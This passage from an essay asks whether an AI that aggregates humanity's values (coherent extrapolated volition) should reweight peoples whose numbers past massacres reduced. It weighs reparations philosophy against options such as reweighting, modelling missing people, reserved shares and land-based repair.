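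Descendants can inherit a claim to stolen property, but not to a vote. If soldiers kill a farmer and take his farm, his daughter can claim it because he could have left it to her. He couldn't have left her his vote. Had he died peacefully, she would still have only one vote, and nobody would think the electorate had robbed her. A share in CEV works the same way, so the murdered members of a people left no shares for anyone to inherit.

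In a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that satirizes democracy, Nozick imagines political influence as property. People sell rights over their own lives until everyone owns exactly one share in everyone else. Even there, nobody ends up with the shares of the dead. His principle of rectification supports returning land and goods to a massacred people's heirs, but it doesn't support changing the survivors' weights, because each survivor would have held one share without the massacre too.

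### Inherited debts and continuing harm

The philosopher Bernard Boxill argued in 2003 that enslaved people were owed compensation that nobody paid, and that their descendants inherited the claim. This explains why an old debt can still be due, and it doesn't require the descendants to be badly off. But on this argument, descendants can inherit only what the original victims could claim. That included wages, land and damages, but not a weight in coherent extrapolated volition, which nobody had promised them.

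A claim based on continuing harm does better, because it starts from a loss that living people suffer themselves. On this model, as Lambrecht (2025) states it in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, someone has a claim to redress for a wrongful act if and only if they suffer an injury that results from it. Most defenders of the model count people as injured if they are worse off than they would have been without the act.

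In the earlier example, a massacre has left group B with 5 people out of 100 instead of 20. Each living member of B has one share, the same as he would have had without the massacre. But he has fewer allies, so under averaging he gets 14 percent for wild nature instead of 26.

That is a real loss to him, though people have no general right to allies. A vegan can't demand compensation when too few others become vegans. The member of B has a complaint only because somebody killed the people who would have agreed with him or raised children who did. It is unclear how far a claim can reach along such a causal chain. In one of Lambrecht's examples, a thief takes a woman's bicycle, so she rides the bus, catches a cold and gives it to a colleague, who cancels a holiday in the Bahamas. The resort owner loses money, but the thief surely owes him nothing.

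The killers affected B's influence much more directly than that, and people who set out to destroy a nation usually mean to end its influence. So continuing harm gives some support for changing the weights, and more than Nozick's principle does. The argument still faces two objections about causes and identity.

The objection about causes is that many other events could have produced the same injury. Lambrecht gives the example of a black American who seems to be worse off today because of slavery. Even if nobody had been enslaved, later governments might have left him equally badly off through some other racist policy, in which case slavery made no difference to his position. The same difficulty arises for Indigenous Americans, since the next smallpox epidemic might have killed some of the people the conquerors murdered.

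Some philosophers use a looser test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of events sufficient for the result. The murders would pass that test, but so would far too many other acts. Suppose a man parks across his neighbour's driveway, so she has to take the bus, and she is injured when terrorists attack it. By the looser test, he helped cause her injuries. Lambrecht thinks he owes her something for the trespass but nothing for the attack.

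*Reparations, Relational Equality, and Causation*, a reply to the philosopher Motchoulski, describes his related argument that after so many intervening events, nobody can know whether past injustice caused a present harm or a missing inheritance. This argument is slightly weaker for headcounts than for wealth, because it is clear that injustice lowered headcounts even where it is unclear by how much.

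Many recent writers ask whether present arrangements are unjust instead of tracing causes, and they treat history as the explanation of how those arrangements became so. Garner (2024), in *A troubled inheritance*, calls this a popular way of connecting old injustices to the present. Butt, in *What Structural Injustice Theory Leaves Out*, discusses Alasia Nuti's version, which focuses on past wrongs that social structures keep reproducing. On this approach, if a people's language is dying because the state funds schools only in another language, they have a claim today, whoever started it.

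Applied to CEV, the structural argument would imply that B's members shouldn't have to live permanently at the mercy of a majority. But a people who had always been small would be in the same position and deserve the same protection. The argument therefore supports safeguards for small groups in general. It doesn't justify giving B 20 shares and a people of the same size who escaped massacre only 5.

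### Descendants who would not otherwise exist

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a more radical objection to claims based on harm. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. An event as large as the slave trade or the conquest of the Americas changed who met whom, and when, across whole continents, so within a few generations it had changed the identity of everyone born.

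Suppose a living member of B has a life worth living. Without the massacre he wouldn't have existed, so he wouldn't have had more influence. If a claim to redress requires an injury, and an injury requires being worse off than one would otherwise have been, he has no claim. The same reasoning applies to the living members of A, who also wouldn't have existed without the massacre.

The non-identity problem doesn't apply to anyone who was already alive when the wrong happened. A Cree woman who went to a residential school can say that it left her worse off, but her descendants may not be able to. Living survivors of the schools and of the Holocaust can therefore still make claims based on harm, while the problem casts doubt on such claims by nearly everyone descended from earlier victims.

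One reply is to redefine injury. The philosopher Lukas Meyer counts people as injured if an act leaves them below the level needed for a minimally good life, whatever the alternative would have been. Lambrecht objects that, under this definition, stealing a bicycle injures hardly anyone. He adds that many descendants of Jews who fled pogroms for North America now live well above any such level and would have no claim. Elizabeth Harman instead counts pain, early death or bodily damage as injuries in themselves, but her definition also has difficulty counting the bicycle theft as an injury. Neither definition suits shares of influence, because each of B's members has as large a share as everyone else and so doesn't obviously fall below any minimum.

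Another reply bases the claim on a wrong committed after the claimant was born. Suppose a father was owed compensation and the government refused to pay it after his daughter was born. The refusal harmed her, and her existence didn't depend on it. Her children can make the same claim about their own childhoods, so a series of new wrongs connects the original injustice to people alive now. Boxill has defended an argument of this kind.

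Choosing a counting rule for CEV is a new act, and B's living members will already exist when the programmers do it. If equal shares wrong those members, non-identity is no defence, but someone still has to show that equal shares wrong them. The chain can carry forward a debt first owed to the massacre's survivors, but the objection to Nozick also applies here, because those survivors weren't owed their relatives' votes either.

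Philosophers could also give up the principle that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Krister Bykvist argues that they should in a paper in Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2020). Most people think that creating a very unhappy person makes the world worse, yet it is hard to see how she could have been better off never existing.

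Baum could use this to argue that a future with less concern for nature is worse, even if no living Indigenous person would otherwise have had more say. But no particular person has that complaint, and it would be just as strong if the missing conservationists had died of natural causes. It gives a reason to prefer certain values, but does not show that a people is owed a correction.

### Being wronged without being worse off

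Lambrecht thinks the mistake is requiring an injury. On his preferred model, a person has a claim to redress if and only if the act wronged him. A stranger who sneaks into your house and sleeps in your bed while you are away has wronged you, even if he leaves no trace and you never find out. If past acts can wrong people who live later, the victims' descendants can have claims that don't depend on comparing their lives to lives they could never have had.

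Lambrecht sketches two accounts of how an act could wrong somebody who wasn't yet born, but endorses neither in detail. Rahul Kumar argues that American slavery marked black people as a type with inferior standing, so it wronged everyone of that type, including those alive now. Douglas Sanderson argues that colonial governments violated, and still violate, Indigenous peoples' right to develop their own political institutions.

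Critics reply that somebody who owes his life to a wrong would have waived his right against it, much as an unconscious patient would agree to life-saving surgery. Lambrecht answers that the point of a right is that other people can't waive it for you. He adds that descendants have strong moral reasons to refuse. A man might well refuse to consent to the enslavement of his great-grandparents even though he would otherwise never have been born.

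Of the arguments for repair, this one seems to deserve the most weight, because neither the non-identity problem nor doubts about causation defeat it. The reasons the act was wrong also determine what would put it right. Lambrecht (2024), in *On the necessity of a pluralist theory of reparations for historical injustice*, describes as widely shared the intuition that reparations should reflect the particular injustice. For example, a thief who took a bicycle should restore its owner's control over it and make up for what she lost in the meantime.

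Kumar sees the repair for inferior status as equal status, along with the money needed to make it real. An AI that gives everyone one share already treats people as equals in one respect, and unequal shares could work against the repair. Sanderson sees the repair as restoring Indigenous peoples' control of their own institutions. That might mean an AI should leave certain territories and decisions alone unless the people concerned agree, but it wouldn't give them extra influence over what happens elsewhere.

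A massacre is harder to fit to either pattern. Killing is wrong because it takes someone's life, and no repair can restore that. If the killers also meant to silence a people, one could argue that the repair should give that people back its voice in proportion to what was taken. This is the most likely way to get from Lambrecht's model to changed weights, but he doesn't make the argument. He sets aside the claims of groups and asks only whether individuals have a claim, without saying how large it should be.

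### Waldron's waterholes

Jeremy Waldron argued in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992) that changed circumstances can make an unjust holding just. "Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis" (2004) illustrates this with an example. Several groups live on a plain, each with its own waterhole. Out of greed, group F forces its way into group G's waterhole and won't let G use F's in return. Later, a drought dries up every waterhole in the east except G's. F's members now have a right to share G's waterhole, as they would have even if they had never forced their way in, so the sharing that began as an injustice is now required by justice.

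In a harder version, the invasion itself creates the need. If F had stayed put, its members could have walked to a waterhole in the west when their own dried up, but that waterhole is too far from G's for their infants to survive the journey. Waldron thinks G has to share with the infants, who didn't invade anyone, even though they are there only because of their parents' crime.

Waldron developed the idea for New Zealand, where the British Crown bought most of the South Island, 34 million acres, from the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu for a little over £14,750. The country now has about twenty times as many people as it did in 1840, and nearly all of them have nowhere else to go. Waldron says that people who find themselves side by side must share what is there "as though they were a new community". He accepts apologies and at least symbolic compensation, but rejects any scheme in which the original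 owners' descendants take back their title or "participate from a privileged position in setting the terms" for everyone else.

Reweighting would give B something close to that privileged position. Waldron's argument may even fit influence better than land, because an unhappy settler could in principle move, but CEV would shape one future for everybody. The great-grandchildren of invaders therefore need a say in it as much as anyone does.

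They need a say, but not necessarily a full share. Cutting each member of A from 1 share to 0.84 would still leave them a say, whereas sending F's infants west would kill them. Settled expectations don't protect the full share either, because nobody has built a life around a fixed percentage of an AI that doesn't exist. Truccone reports in *Legacies of Historical Injustice* that the philosopher Daniel Loewe argues present citizens' legitimate expectations should take precedence over historical claims to territory, but that argument is about land, where people have built houses and raised families.

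Waldron's critics limit the argument in other ways. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, holds that it shows only that some unjust distributions of property may become just in limited circumstances, and he doubts that the colonization of Australia met them. Sanderson replies, in an abstract that Turtle Talk posted as *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"* (2011), that the wrongs against Indigenous people are still going on. If a government breaks a treaty this year, no change of circumstances since 1840 can excuse it. Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes Waldron's warning that everything depends on which changes matter morally and whether they have happened.

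Harrison's *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (2021) offers a compromise, which Lambrecht adopts. Restitution returns the thing itself, while reparation makes up for the wrong in some other way. If I steal your bicycle and wreck it, I can't return it, but I still owe you money and an apology. Similarly, the drought may defeat G's claim to exclude F without defeating G's claim to payment.

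Droughts also end, and Waldron says that F may stay at least until its members can practicably leave. A superintelligence that made land, water and houses plentiful might remove the need that superseded the older claim, and some peoples could then recover places they lost without driving anyone into poverty. Supersession counts against restoring B's former share of influence, but it still allows for compensation and could one day make it easier to return land. It doesn't show that every share must be equal.

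### Claims that fade

George Sher asked in "Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights" (1981) why people feel so little need to compensate anyone for wrongs committed many centuries ago. His answer concerns what happens between the wrong and the present. Suppose a law school rejects a man because of prejudice. If it had admitted him, he might have worked hard and become a rich lawyer. He deserves compensation for the lost chance, but his claim to all of that lawyer's income is weaker, because he never did the work.

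Sher argued that compensation should cover only the automatic effects of a wrong. After a few generations, he argued, almost all of the difference between the actual world and the one without the wrong comes instead from what people did, or would have done, in the meantime.

DellaPergola's highest projection for the Jewish population shows how this could work for headcounts. Of the 20.4 million people missing by 2020, about 6 million represent people the Nazis murdered. The other 14.4 million depend on later marriages, births and decisions to stay in the community. For the Americas, after more than 500 years, nearly all of the missing population depends on such choices.

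Sher does not say how fast claims fade. If 90 percent of a claim survived each generation, 73 percent would be left after three generations and 12 percent after twenty. Indigenous Americans are now 0.7 percent of humanity and might have been 12.6 percent, so after twenty generations the gap would support a correction of about 1.4 percentage points. With a lower survival rate, the correction would quickly approach zero.

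But Sher's reasoning depends on the idea that people earn things, and nobody earns a share in CEV. The lawyer would have earned his salary by working, while B's missing members would each have had a share just for being alive. Part of the argument still applies, because whether they would have been alive depends on choices that other people never made, but the argument is weaker for influence than for income.

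The usual reply is that if governments keep seizing land or refusing compensation, the claim of a person born in 1990 may rest on a wrong done in 1995, and so have hardly begun to fade. Victims' own conduct may matter too. Truccone describes an article by David Miller on when their responses to an injustice should affect their compensation. Fading limits how large a correction could be if some other argument justified one, but is not itself a reason to change anyone's weight. The limit would be much tighter for Cortés's victims than for Hitler's.

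### Less for people who did no wrong

The weights must add up to a fixed total, so extra weight for one people means less for everyone else. The table compares four corrections, calculated from the population figures given earlier. A weight of 1 is an equal share.

| Correction | Each member's weight | Everyone else's weight |
|---|---|---|
| B raised from 5 percent to 20 percent | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| Indigenous Americans raised to 12.6 percent | 17.2 | 0.88 |
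| Indigenous Americans raised to 1.4 percent | 1.9 | 0.99 |
| Jews raised to 3.3 per 1,000, DellaPergola's middle projection | 1.8 | 0.999 |

In most of these cases, each outsider's weight would fall only slightly, but all outsiders would lose the same proportion. A landless labourer in Bihar would lose as much as a Montana rancher whose great-grandfather seized his land from the Crow. Some of the gains would also go to people who are not poor. *Reparations to the Privileged?* argues that most current theories of reparations imply that a worse-off group must sometimes pay a better-off one, if the better-off group was once the victim. A theory that changed weights by ancestry would have the same result.

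The deeper objection is that a larger share would give people born into B a higher rank than everyone else. Wendt (2025), in *The Practice Account of Political Authority*, takes moral equality to mean at least that people have equal rights. He thinks some people can still hold authority over others if the arrangement respects the rights everyone has and the rules give everyone a chance at the position. If only white men could hold office, there would obviously be no moral equality. A quadruple share open only to people born into B seems to fail the second condition. When apartheid ended, black South Africans voted in 1994 with one vote each, like everyone else, and got no extra votes to make up for the decades of elections they had missed.

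A defender of the correction can reply that A's members have no right to what they would lose. Without the massacre, the 95 members of A would have lived alongside about 24 members of B. Each member of A would then have had one vote in 119 instead of one in 100, so the massacre raised each one's influence by nearly a fifth, and a weight of 0.84 removes that gain. (This sets aside the non-identity problem by assuming that the same members of A would have existed either way.) Someone who innocently buys a stolen painting often has to give it back, and A's members are in a similar position.

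This is a good answer to A's complaint about losing influence, but it doesn't explain why B's living members should get that influence. Each of them would also have had one vote in 119. The correction gives each of them nearly five times that, because they also cast the votes of the 19 missing people. If nobody cast those votes, the correction would not change the relative influence of A's 95 members and B's 5.

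So equal standing rules out the correction if the extra weight is supposed to belong to B's members as individuals. It might not rule it out if they hold the missing votes in trust for someone else. They can't hold them for the missing people, most of whom never lived and have no wishes to pass on, so they would have to hold them for B as a whole.

### Whether a people can hold the claim

Ngāi Tahu can sue, own land and sign agreements. In 1998, the New Zealand government apologized to the tribe and settled its claims for NZ$170 million, although everyone who had signed the original sales was long dead. If the tribe is the same body that sold the South Island, it has lost something it once had, and its claim doesn't depend on which of its present members would have existed without that loss.

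Truccone reports David Heyd's view that appealing to groups doesn't avoid the non-identity problem. Waldron doubts that Māori tribes have survived unchanged. He says their character is entirely different from what it was a century and a half ago, and many descendants of their former members have little to do with them. But a changed character doesn't obviously make a tribe a different group. France has also changed a great deal since 1860, and people still expect it to honour its treaties.

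If a people can hold claims, the easiest one for it to establish is a claim to govern itself. Thomason, in *A Kantian Argument for Sovereignty Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, argues that Kant's political theory has to include sovereignty for Indigenous peoples, and that this sovereignty isn't a remedy for historical injustice. A people with that right could ask an AI to leave its territory and institutions alone. Its right would be the same whether it had 5,000 members or 5 million.

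A claim to influence over everyone's future goes much further. Where peoples have a collective say in wider affairs, it often doesn't depend on their numbers. Nauru, with about 12,000 inhabitants, has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, and so does India. Nauru would keep its vote after a massacre as long as the state survived. If CEV gave every people one seat alongside the shares of individuals, the seat would protect B without anyone having to estimate how many members B should have had.

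Giving each people an equal seat would be a different correction from Baum's, and its effect would depend on what counts as a people. By one common estimate, there are more than 5,000 Indigenous peoples. If each had a seat as large as China's, Indigenous peoples, who make up about 6 percent of the world's population, would hold nearly all the seats. Someone would also have to speak for each people, and a Catholic great-grandmother who went to a residential school might not want the same representative as a neighbour who still follows the old ceremonies.

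Reweighting by the counterfactual population mixes the two ideas. It treats influence as belonging to a people when it gives the missing members' votes to the living, but it measures that influence by counting individuals. One possible defence is that a people's rightful say in common affairs grows with its numbers, and that nobody may reduce its say by killing its members. None of the arguments from land and wages establishes that principle. Someone who wants to change weights on grounds of justice has to argue for it separately and accept that only a surviving people can hold the claim. The last known member of the Beothuk, the Indigenous people of Newfoundland, died in 1829. If Beothuk descendants survive in other communities, they might take up the claim, but a people with no descendants would get nothing.

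## Ways to correct the input and what each requires

The first response Baum lists is to do nothing, which he calls the current state of practice. Designers would combine people's values as they find them and accept whatever effect past violence had on the count. He thinks they should reject this option as long as there is significant room for manipulation. Since he wrote that in 2024, several teams have collected values from the public for use in language models, and their choice of participants shows whom they want to represent.

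### Whom current projects represent

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked chatbot answers to contested questions. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and adopted some changes. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English, which OpenAI acknowledges biased the selection.

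The same participants rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria in two versions in *CoVal*. The first keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per question, and they say it often reflects the participants' dominant perspectives. The second keeps conflicting criteria and scores each by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts only twice as much as one that a single person rated equally highly. This greatly reduces the advantage of being rated by many people, but it helps every criterion that few people rated, whatever the reason.

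For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They matched each sample to the country's present population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took 100 survey respondents from each of 20 countries, matched by sex, age and education, so each Indian respondent stands for more than 80 times as many people as each Zimbabwean. This imbalance matters less because they trained a separate model for each country they tested. But a people who make up 1 percent of a country's population would still supply only about one respondent.

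Other projects limit their scope to a single country. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss language model, describes an 11-article charter and a survey that asked 163 Swiss residents whether they agreed with it. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that a society write a constitution for its own AI and revise it as its norms change.

All of these projects sample people who are alive now, and none adds places or weight for people whom past violence removed from the population. Zhang and Lu object that preferences aren't neutral inputs, because historical inequalities shape how people form them. Their objection concerns the value effect, so a more representative sample of living people wouldn't answer it.

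Baum saw little need to correct the research systems of 2024 because they had little effect on the world. That reason applies less to a document that governs a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### Reweighting the living

Pollsters already give people unequal weights for a different reason, which is to make a sample match a population. A third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people. To match humanity, a pollster would give each American a weight of about one eighth and most other participants a weight above one. The target is a real population that census officials have counted, and the extra weight stands for living people whom the pollster could have asked. Weighting couldn't represent people who can't read English, because the sample includes none of them.

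CEV would consult everyone alive, so it has no sample to correct. Reweighting borrows the pollster's arithmetic and replaces the target with a population that never existed. For groups A and B, the designer enters the present shares, 95 and 5, and the shares without the massacre, 80 and 20. The resulting weights, 0.84 and 4, give a member of B 4.75 times the weight of a member of A. Under averaging, they raise the share for wild nature from 14 percent to 26. (The calculations about A and B in this section come from no source.)

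Unequal weights make even a poll less precise. By a standard formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, a poll of 100 people weighted like this is only as precise as a poll of 68 people with equal weights. CEV has no sampling error, but it would still use five people to represent twenty, and the five may be a poor guide to the rest. If assimilation has led three of the five to adopt A's view that 10 percent is enough for nature, the same weights produce 16 percent instead of 26.

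Weighting people by ancestry makes the values of a member of A count for less even if that person loves forests as much as anyone in B, because ancestry is only a rough proxy for values. An alternative is to give extra weight to people who hold certain values, but Baum compares this to gerrymandering.

### Mixed descent and the record of who belongs

Assigning the weights also requires sorting everyone into A or B. Suppose 90 of the 100 people have only A ancestors, 2 have only B ancestors, and 8 have one parent from each group. If the designer still wants B to have 20 shares in total, each person's weight depends on how the membership rule classifies those 8.

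| Who counts as B | Only B ancestors | One parent from each | Only A ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a B ancestor | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Each person in proportion to ancestry | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| Only people with no A ancestors | 10.0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The first rule is generous, but after enough generations of intermarriage it may cover nearly everyone in a region. The second needs a family tree for every living person and gives siblings-in-law votes of different weight depending on their ancestry. The third puts people at a disadvantage because of whom their parents married.

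Real figures are just as sensitive to how a group is defined. In the 2020 United States census, 3.7 million people gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, while 9.7 million gave it alone or with another race. If the group's total weight were fixed, each person counted would get 2.6 times as much weight under the narrower definition as under the wider one.

Many people also descend from both wrongdoers and victims, or from a people who were both. Before the American Civil War, some Cherokees enslaved black people. An 1866 treaty gave the freed people the rights of Cherokee citizens, but federal officials later put them on a separate list and usually left out their Cherokee ancestry. In 2007, Cherokee voters took citizenship away from about 2,800 descendants of the freed people, but a federal court ruled in the descendants' favour in 2017. A correction for conquest would give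 extra weight to Cherokees whose ancestors owned slaves, and whether it covered the descendants of those slaves would depend on the list it used.

Keeping such lists can be dangerous. In the 1930s, Belgian officials in Rwanda issued identity cards that recorded each holder as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, and in 1994 killers at roadblocks used the cards to identify Tutsi. A superintelligence might infer ancestry from DNA without keeping a public register, but peoples don't always define membership by DNA. The Cherokee Nation requires a documented ancestor on a federal roll from the early 1900s, and its officials reject genetic tests as proof of citizenship. If the AI used its own definition, it would be deciding who is Cherokee.

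### The starting date

The history of the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, shows how much a correction's start date can matter. About 1,700 Moriori lived there in 1835, when two Māori groups, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded. They killed some 300 people and enslaved the rest. By 1862, only about 100 Moriori were left.

In 1870, New Zealand's Native Land Court awarded more than 97 percent of the land in the Chatham Islands to Ngāti Mutunga, because they had held it in 1840, when Britain took sovereignty. If the court had used 1834, the Moriori would have won. The government had also confiscated Ngāti Mutunga's own land on the mainland in the 1860s, so whether they count as conquerors or victims depends on the starting date.

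A start date of 1840 makes sense for New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, because the Crown signed a treaty that year and can answer for what it has done since. CEV would act for all of humanity, so no single government's record could supply a date. Starting in 1948, when the United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention, would leave out the Holocaust, which prompted the convention. Starting when reliable records begin would favour peoples whose killers kept good records.

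Claims could instead weaken with each generation, as Sher's argument about compensation suggests. This would avoid a sudden cut-off, under which a massacre could count fully while one a year earlier didn't count at all. But somebody would have to choose how quickly claims weaken, and would still have to decide which wrongs to include. Famine is a particularly hard case because governments often cause some of the deaths and fail to prevent the rest.

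### Adding minds for the missing people

A designer could leave every living person's weight at 1 and have the AI model the people who are missing. In the example, the AI would add 19 modelled members of B to the 100 living people, giving B 24 of the 119, or about 20 percent. It would then extrapolate all 119 and combine the results.

If the modelled members want the same things as the living ones, modelling the missing members gives the same answer as reweighting but takes much more work. It becomes useful when the massacre's survivors also had to assimilate. Suppose the living members of B now want 50 percent for nature, and their people would have wanted 90 if outsiders had left them alone. Reweighting gives 18 percent, while modelling the 19 missing people with the older values gives about 24. Modelling can therefore correct some of the value effect as well as the headcount effect, whereas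 reweighting corrects only the headcount effect.

The drawback is that the whole difference between 18 and 24 percent comes from the designers' assumption about the missing people's values. The modelled members also outnumber the living ones by 19 to 5, so they would win any vote on B's own language or religion. To bring Indigenous Americans up to 12.6 percent of the count, the AI would have to add about 1.1 billion modelled minds to 60 million living people, who would become a small minority within their own people.

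Experiments with current language models give some idea of how hard the modelling is. Agarwal and colleagues used such models to turn real people's survey answers into invented questions, each with one reply the person would prefer and one they would reject. A simple program identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89 percent of the time using the original answers and 78 percent of the time using the invented material. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The two tests represented the data differently, so the drop may not measure lost information exactly, but the invented material clearly kept much of what distinguished the countries. B's missing members never answered a survey, so the AI would have nothing comparable to start from.

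Models may also give everyone they simulate the same outlook. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and found that every model's English replies favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security. Only 15 percent of sets of four ordinary replies included a traditional one, compared with 60 percent when the researchers asked for four replies representing diverse values. So the models can produce views they normally leave out, but only when asked. A superintelligence would presumably do better, though it would still need some evidence about what a people would have come to value.

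There is also a moral problem if the models are detailed enough to be conscious, because the AI would then be creating people in order to consult them. If modelled minds count, somebody has to limit their number. Baum warns that if AI systems had standing, people could dominate the outcome by copying software onto more hardware.

### A reserved share for each people

Baum says designers should consider whether to divide people into groups, as legislative districts do, or combine everyone's values in a single pool. A reserved share uses both methods. Suppose the designer sets aside a third of all influence, divides it equally between A and B, and distributes the rest by headcount. B gets 16.7 percent from the reserved part and 3.3 percent from the rest, for a total of 20 percent. This method doesn't require anyone to estimate how many members B should have had.

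The result depends instead on how many peoples there are. If A consists of nine peoples, each with its own claim, B gets a tenth of the reserved third, and its total falls to 6.7 percent. A designer therefore needs a rule for deciding which groups count as separate peoples.

New Zealand has tried both a fixed number of reserved seats and a number that follows population. In 1867, Parliament created four seats for Māori, though their population warranted about 15. By 1896, disease, war and the loss of land had reduced Māori to about 42,000 people, less than 6 percent of the population, so four seats out of 74 was close to their share. The fixed number had protected their representation as their population fell, but it held their representation down as the population recovered. In 1993, Māori made up about 13 percent of the population and still had four seats out of 99, though many of them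 voted in general electorates by then.

Since 1996, the number of Māori seats has depended on how many people of Māori descent choose to enrol for them, and there have been seven since 2002. Each Māori seat covers about as many people as a general seat. Voters also cast a party vote, which mostly determines each party's total number of seats and counts the same for everyone. The present system therefore gives Māori representatives of their own without giving any Māori voter extra weight. Applied to B, it would mean a separate delegate with 5 percent of the influence.

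New Zealand also found a simple way to handle mixed descent. Until 1975, the law sorted people by fractions of ancestry, and only those who were exactly half Māori could choose where to vote. Now anyone of Māori descent can choose. This works because the choice doesn't change how much a vote counts. Relying on people's word about their descent would be much harder if one answer made their vote count 4.75 times as much as the other.

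A separate delegate may not help B much if the rest of the parliament can ignore it. In 1986, a New Zealand royal commission recommended abolishing the Māori seats as part of a new voting system, arguing that the seats gave most politicians little reason to care what Māori voters wanted. Many Māori disagreed, and Parliament kept the seats. In CEV, B's delegate would at least represent all of B's members, because the AI could extrapolate each of them instead of relying on whichever leaders were included. But the AI would still need a rule for combining the members' wishes when they disagree.

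### Removing people who would disregard others

Yudkowsky designed the Fallback-CEV he describes on Arbital for cases like one in which 90 percent of humanity, even after extrapolation, would be happy to create artificial people and keep them as slaves. The minority that paid for the AI would then have built something they found monstrous. Fallback-CEV looks at first like a way to take influence from conquerors, but he did not design it for that purpose.

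His remedy lets the project's contributors reject the first result, which requires them to judge whether it is too horrible to allow. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again as a fallback, without the parts of people's minds that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. The AI removes any worry among the extrapolated people that somebody will check the result, so that the check can't influence what they want. It also removes any thought that the fallback might suit the contributors better.

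Arbital appeals to poetic justice to justify leaving out the part of a person that would act without regard for others. Someone who thinks such behaviour is acceptable has no ground for objecting when others treat him the same way.

This test depends on how a mind would use power, regardless of its ancestry. A kind great-grandchild of the soldiers who attacked B would pass, while a survivor who would seize power for revenge would fail. If the test removed a tenth of each group, the shares would stay at 95 and 5 percent. Even if it removed 19 members of A and nobody from B, B's share would rise only to 6.2 percent. For B to reach 20 percent, 75 of A's 95 members would have to fail.

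The filter might never run for B's sake, because leaving 14 percent of resources to nature instead of 26 isn't bad enough to make the contributors vote no. Fallback-CEV could protect B from a majority that wanted to exploit it, which matters more than a few points of influence. But it would protect every small group in the same way, and it can't restore what B lost in the massacre.

### Equal weights with repair elsewhere

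In *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò argues that slavery and colonialism built a world order that still channels advantages to some people and disadvantages to others. He sees reparation as building a just world order, and he thinks those who inherited the advantages should bear more of the burden. He proposes measures such as unconditional cash payments, more climate funding for poorer countries and action against tax havens.

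Táíwò's view aims at a fair arrangement from now on, so it doesn't require anyone to work out how well off a particular person would have been without the slave trade. He wasn't writing about CEV, and a supporter of reweighting could say that influence over a superintelligence is one more advantage to share justly. But a fair arrangement could well give each person one vote, along with enough money and local control to use it.

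Other writing on AI and reparation also suggests alternatives to unequal votes. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes reparation in practice as recognition, concrete relief and direct support, and uses that idea to examine the work of Tattle, an Indian group that builds datasets. These three forms of reparation would all be possible with equal weights.

Giving B land could achieve much of what reweighting does. Suppose the AI gives B control of 20 percent of the world's resources and A the other 80 percent. If B leaves 90 percent of its share to nature and A leaves 10 percent, nature gets 26 percent of the total, the same as under reweighting, even though B has only 5 votes. The designer still has to justify the 20 percent, but can base it on the land that conquerors took. Deeds, treaties and maps are better evidence than guesses about children who were never born. Dividing land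 fails for decisions that can't be divided, such as whether to change the climate or create new kinds of minds.

Protections can also be built into the step that combines people's wishes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives rules that maximize total welfare subject to limits on the harm to any person or group. It applies them to people's actual preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The method assumes that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features.

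A simpler example shows what such a limit could do for B. Each person loses one point for every percentage point between the result and what they want. Total losses are smallest at 10 percent for nature, because A has 95 members. If a rule limits the average loss in B to 60 points, the lowest acceptable figure becomes 30 percent whether B has 20 members, 5 or 1, so the massacre no longer affects the outcome on this question.

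However, the designer has to set the limit at 60 and choose which groups get a limit. If A and B each had a limit of 30, no result would stay within both limits, because their average losses always add up to at least 80. If any group could claim protection, an uncompromising sect could use it to impose its wishes, just as it could if strong feelings got extra weight.

The other difficulty is when to make the repairs. If the AI is meant to return the land after CEV has run, A's majority has a large say in whether it does. Governments could make repairs beforehand, but few have done so on this scale. Designers could build the protections in from the start, but Yudkowsky expects programmers to get that kind of moral rule wrong when they set it in advance.

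### Relying less on people's values

Baum also suggests building AI systems whose ethics don't come from a survey of society's values. His example is a utilitarian AI that maximizes experienced welfare, such as happiness. Killing everyone who held a certain view wouldn't change that AI's goal. He notes that someone might still manipulate it by altering how much living beings can feel.

The massacre would still matter, because the dead members of B and their missing descendants would have no happiness to count. The theory might also conflict with what the living want. If wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life, the AI might leave less than 10 percent of resources to nature, however many members B had. History would no longer affect B's say, but only because neither B nor A would have a say. The programmers would also have to choose an ethical theory for everyone, which Yudkowsky designed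 CEV to avoid.

Under Baum's hybrid, an AI would mainly maximize total experienced welfare and follow society's values wherever doing so didn't significantly reduce that welfare. Suppose any share for nature between 5 and 40 percent produced about the same welfare. The AI could then average people's wishes, and the massacre would still lower the result from 26 percent to 14. If the acceptable range were 20 to 40 percent, the AI would raise the result from 14 percent to 20, which would undo half of the massacre's effect. The designers would still have to decide how much each member of B should count within that range.

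## What each counting rule rewards

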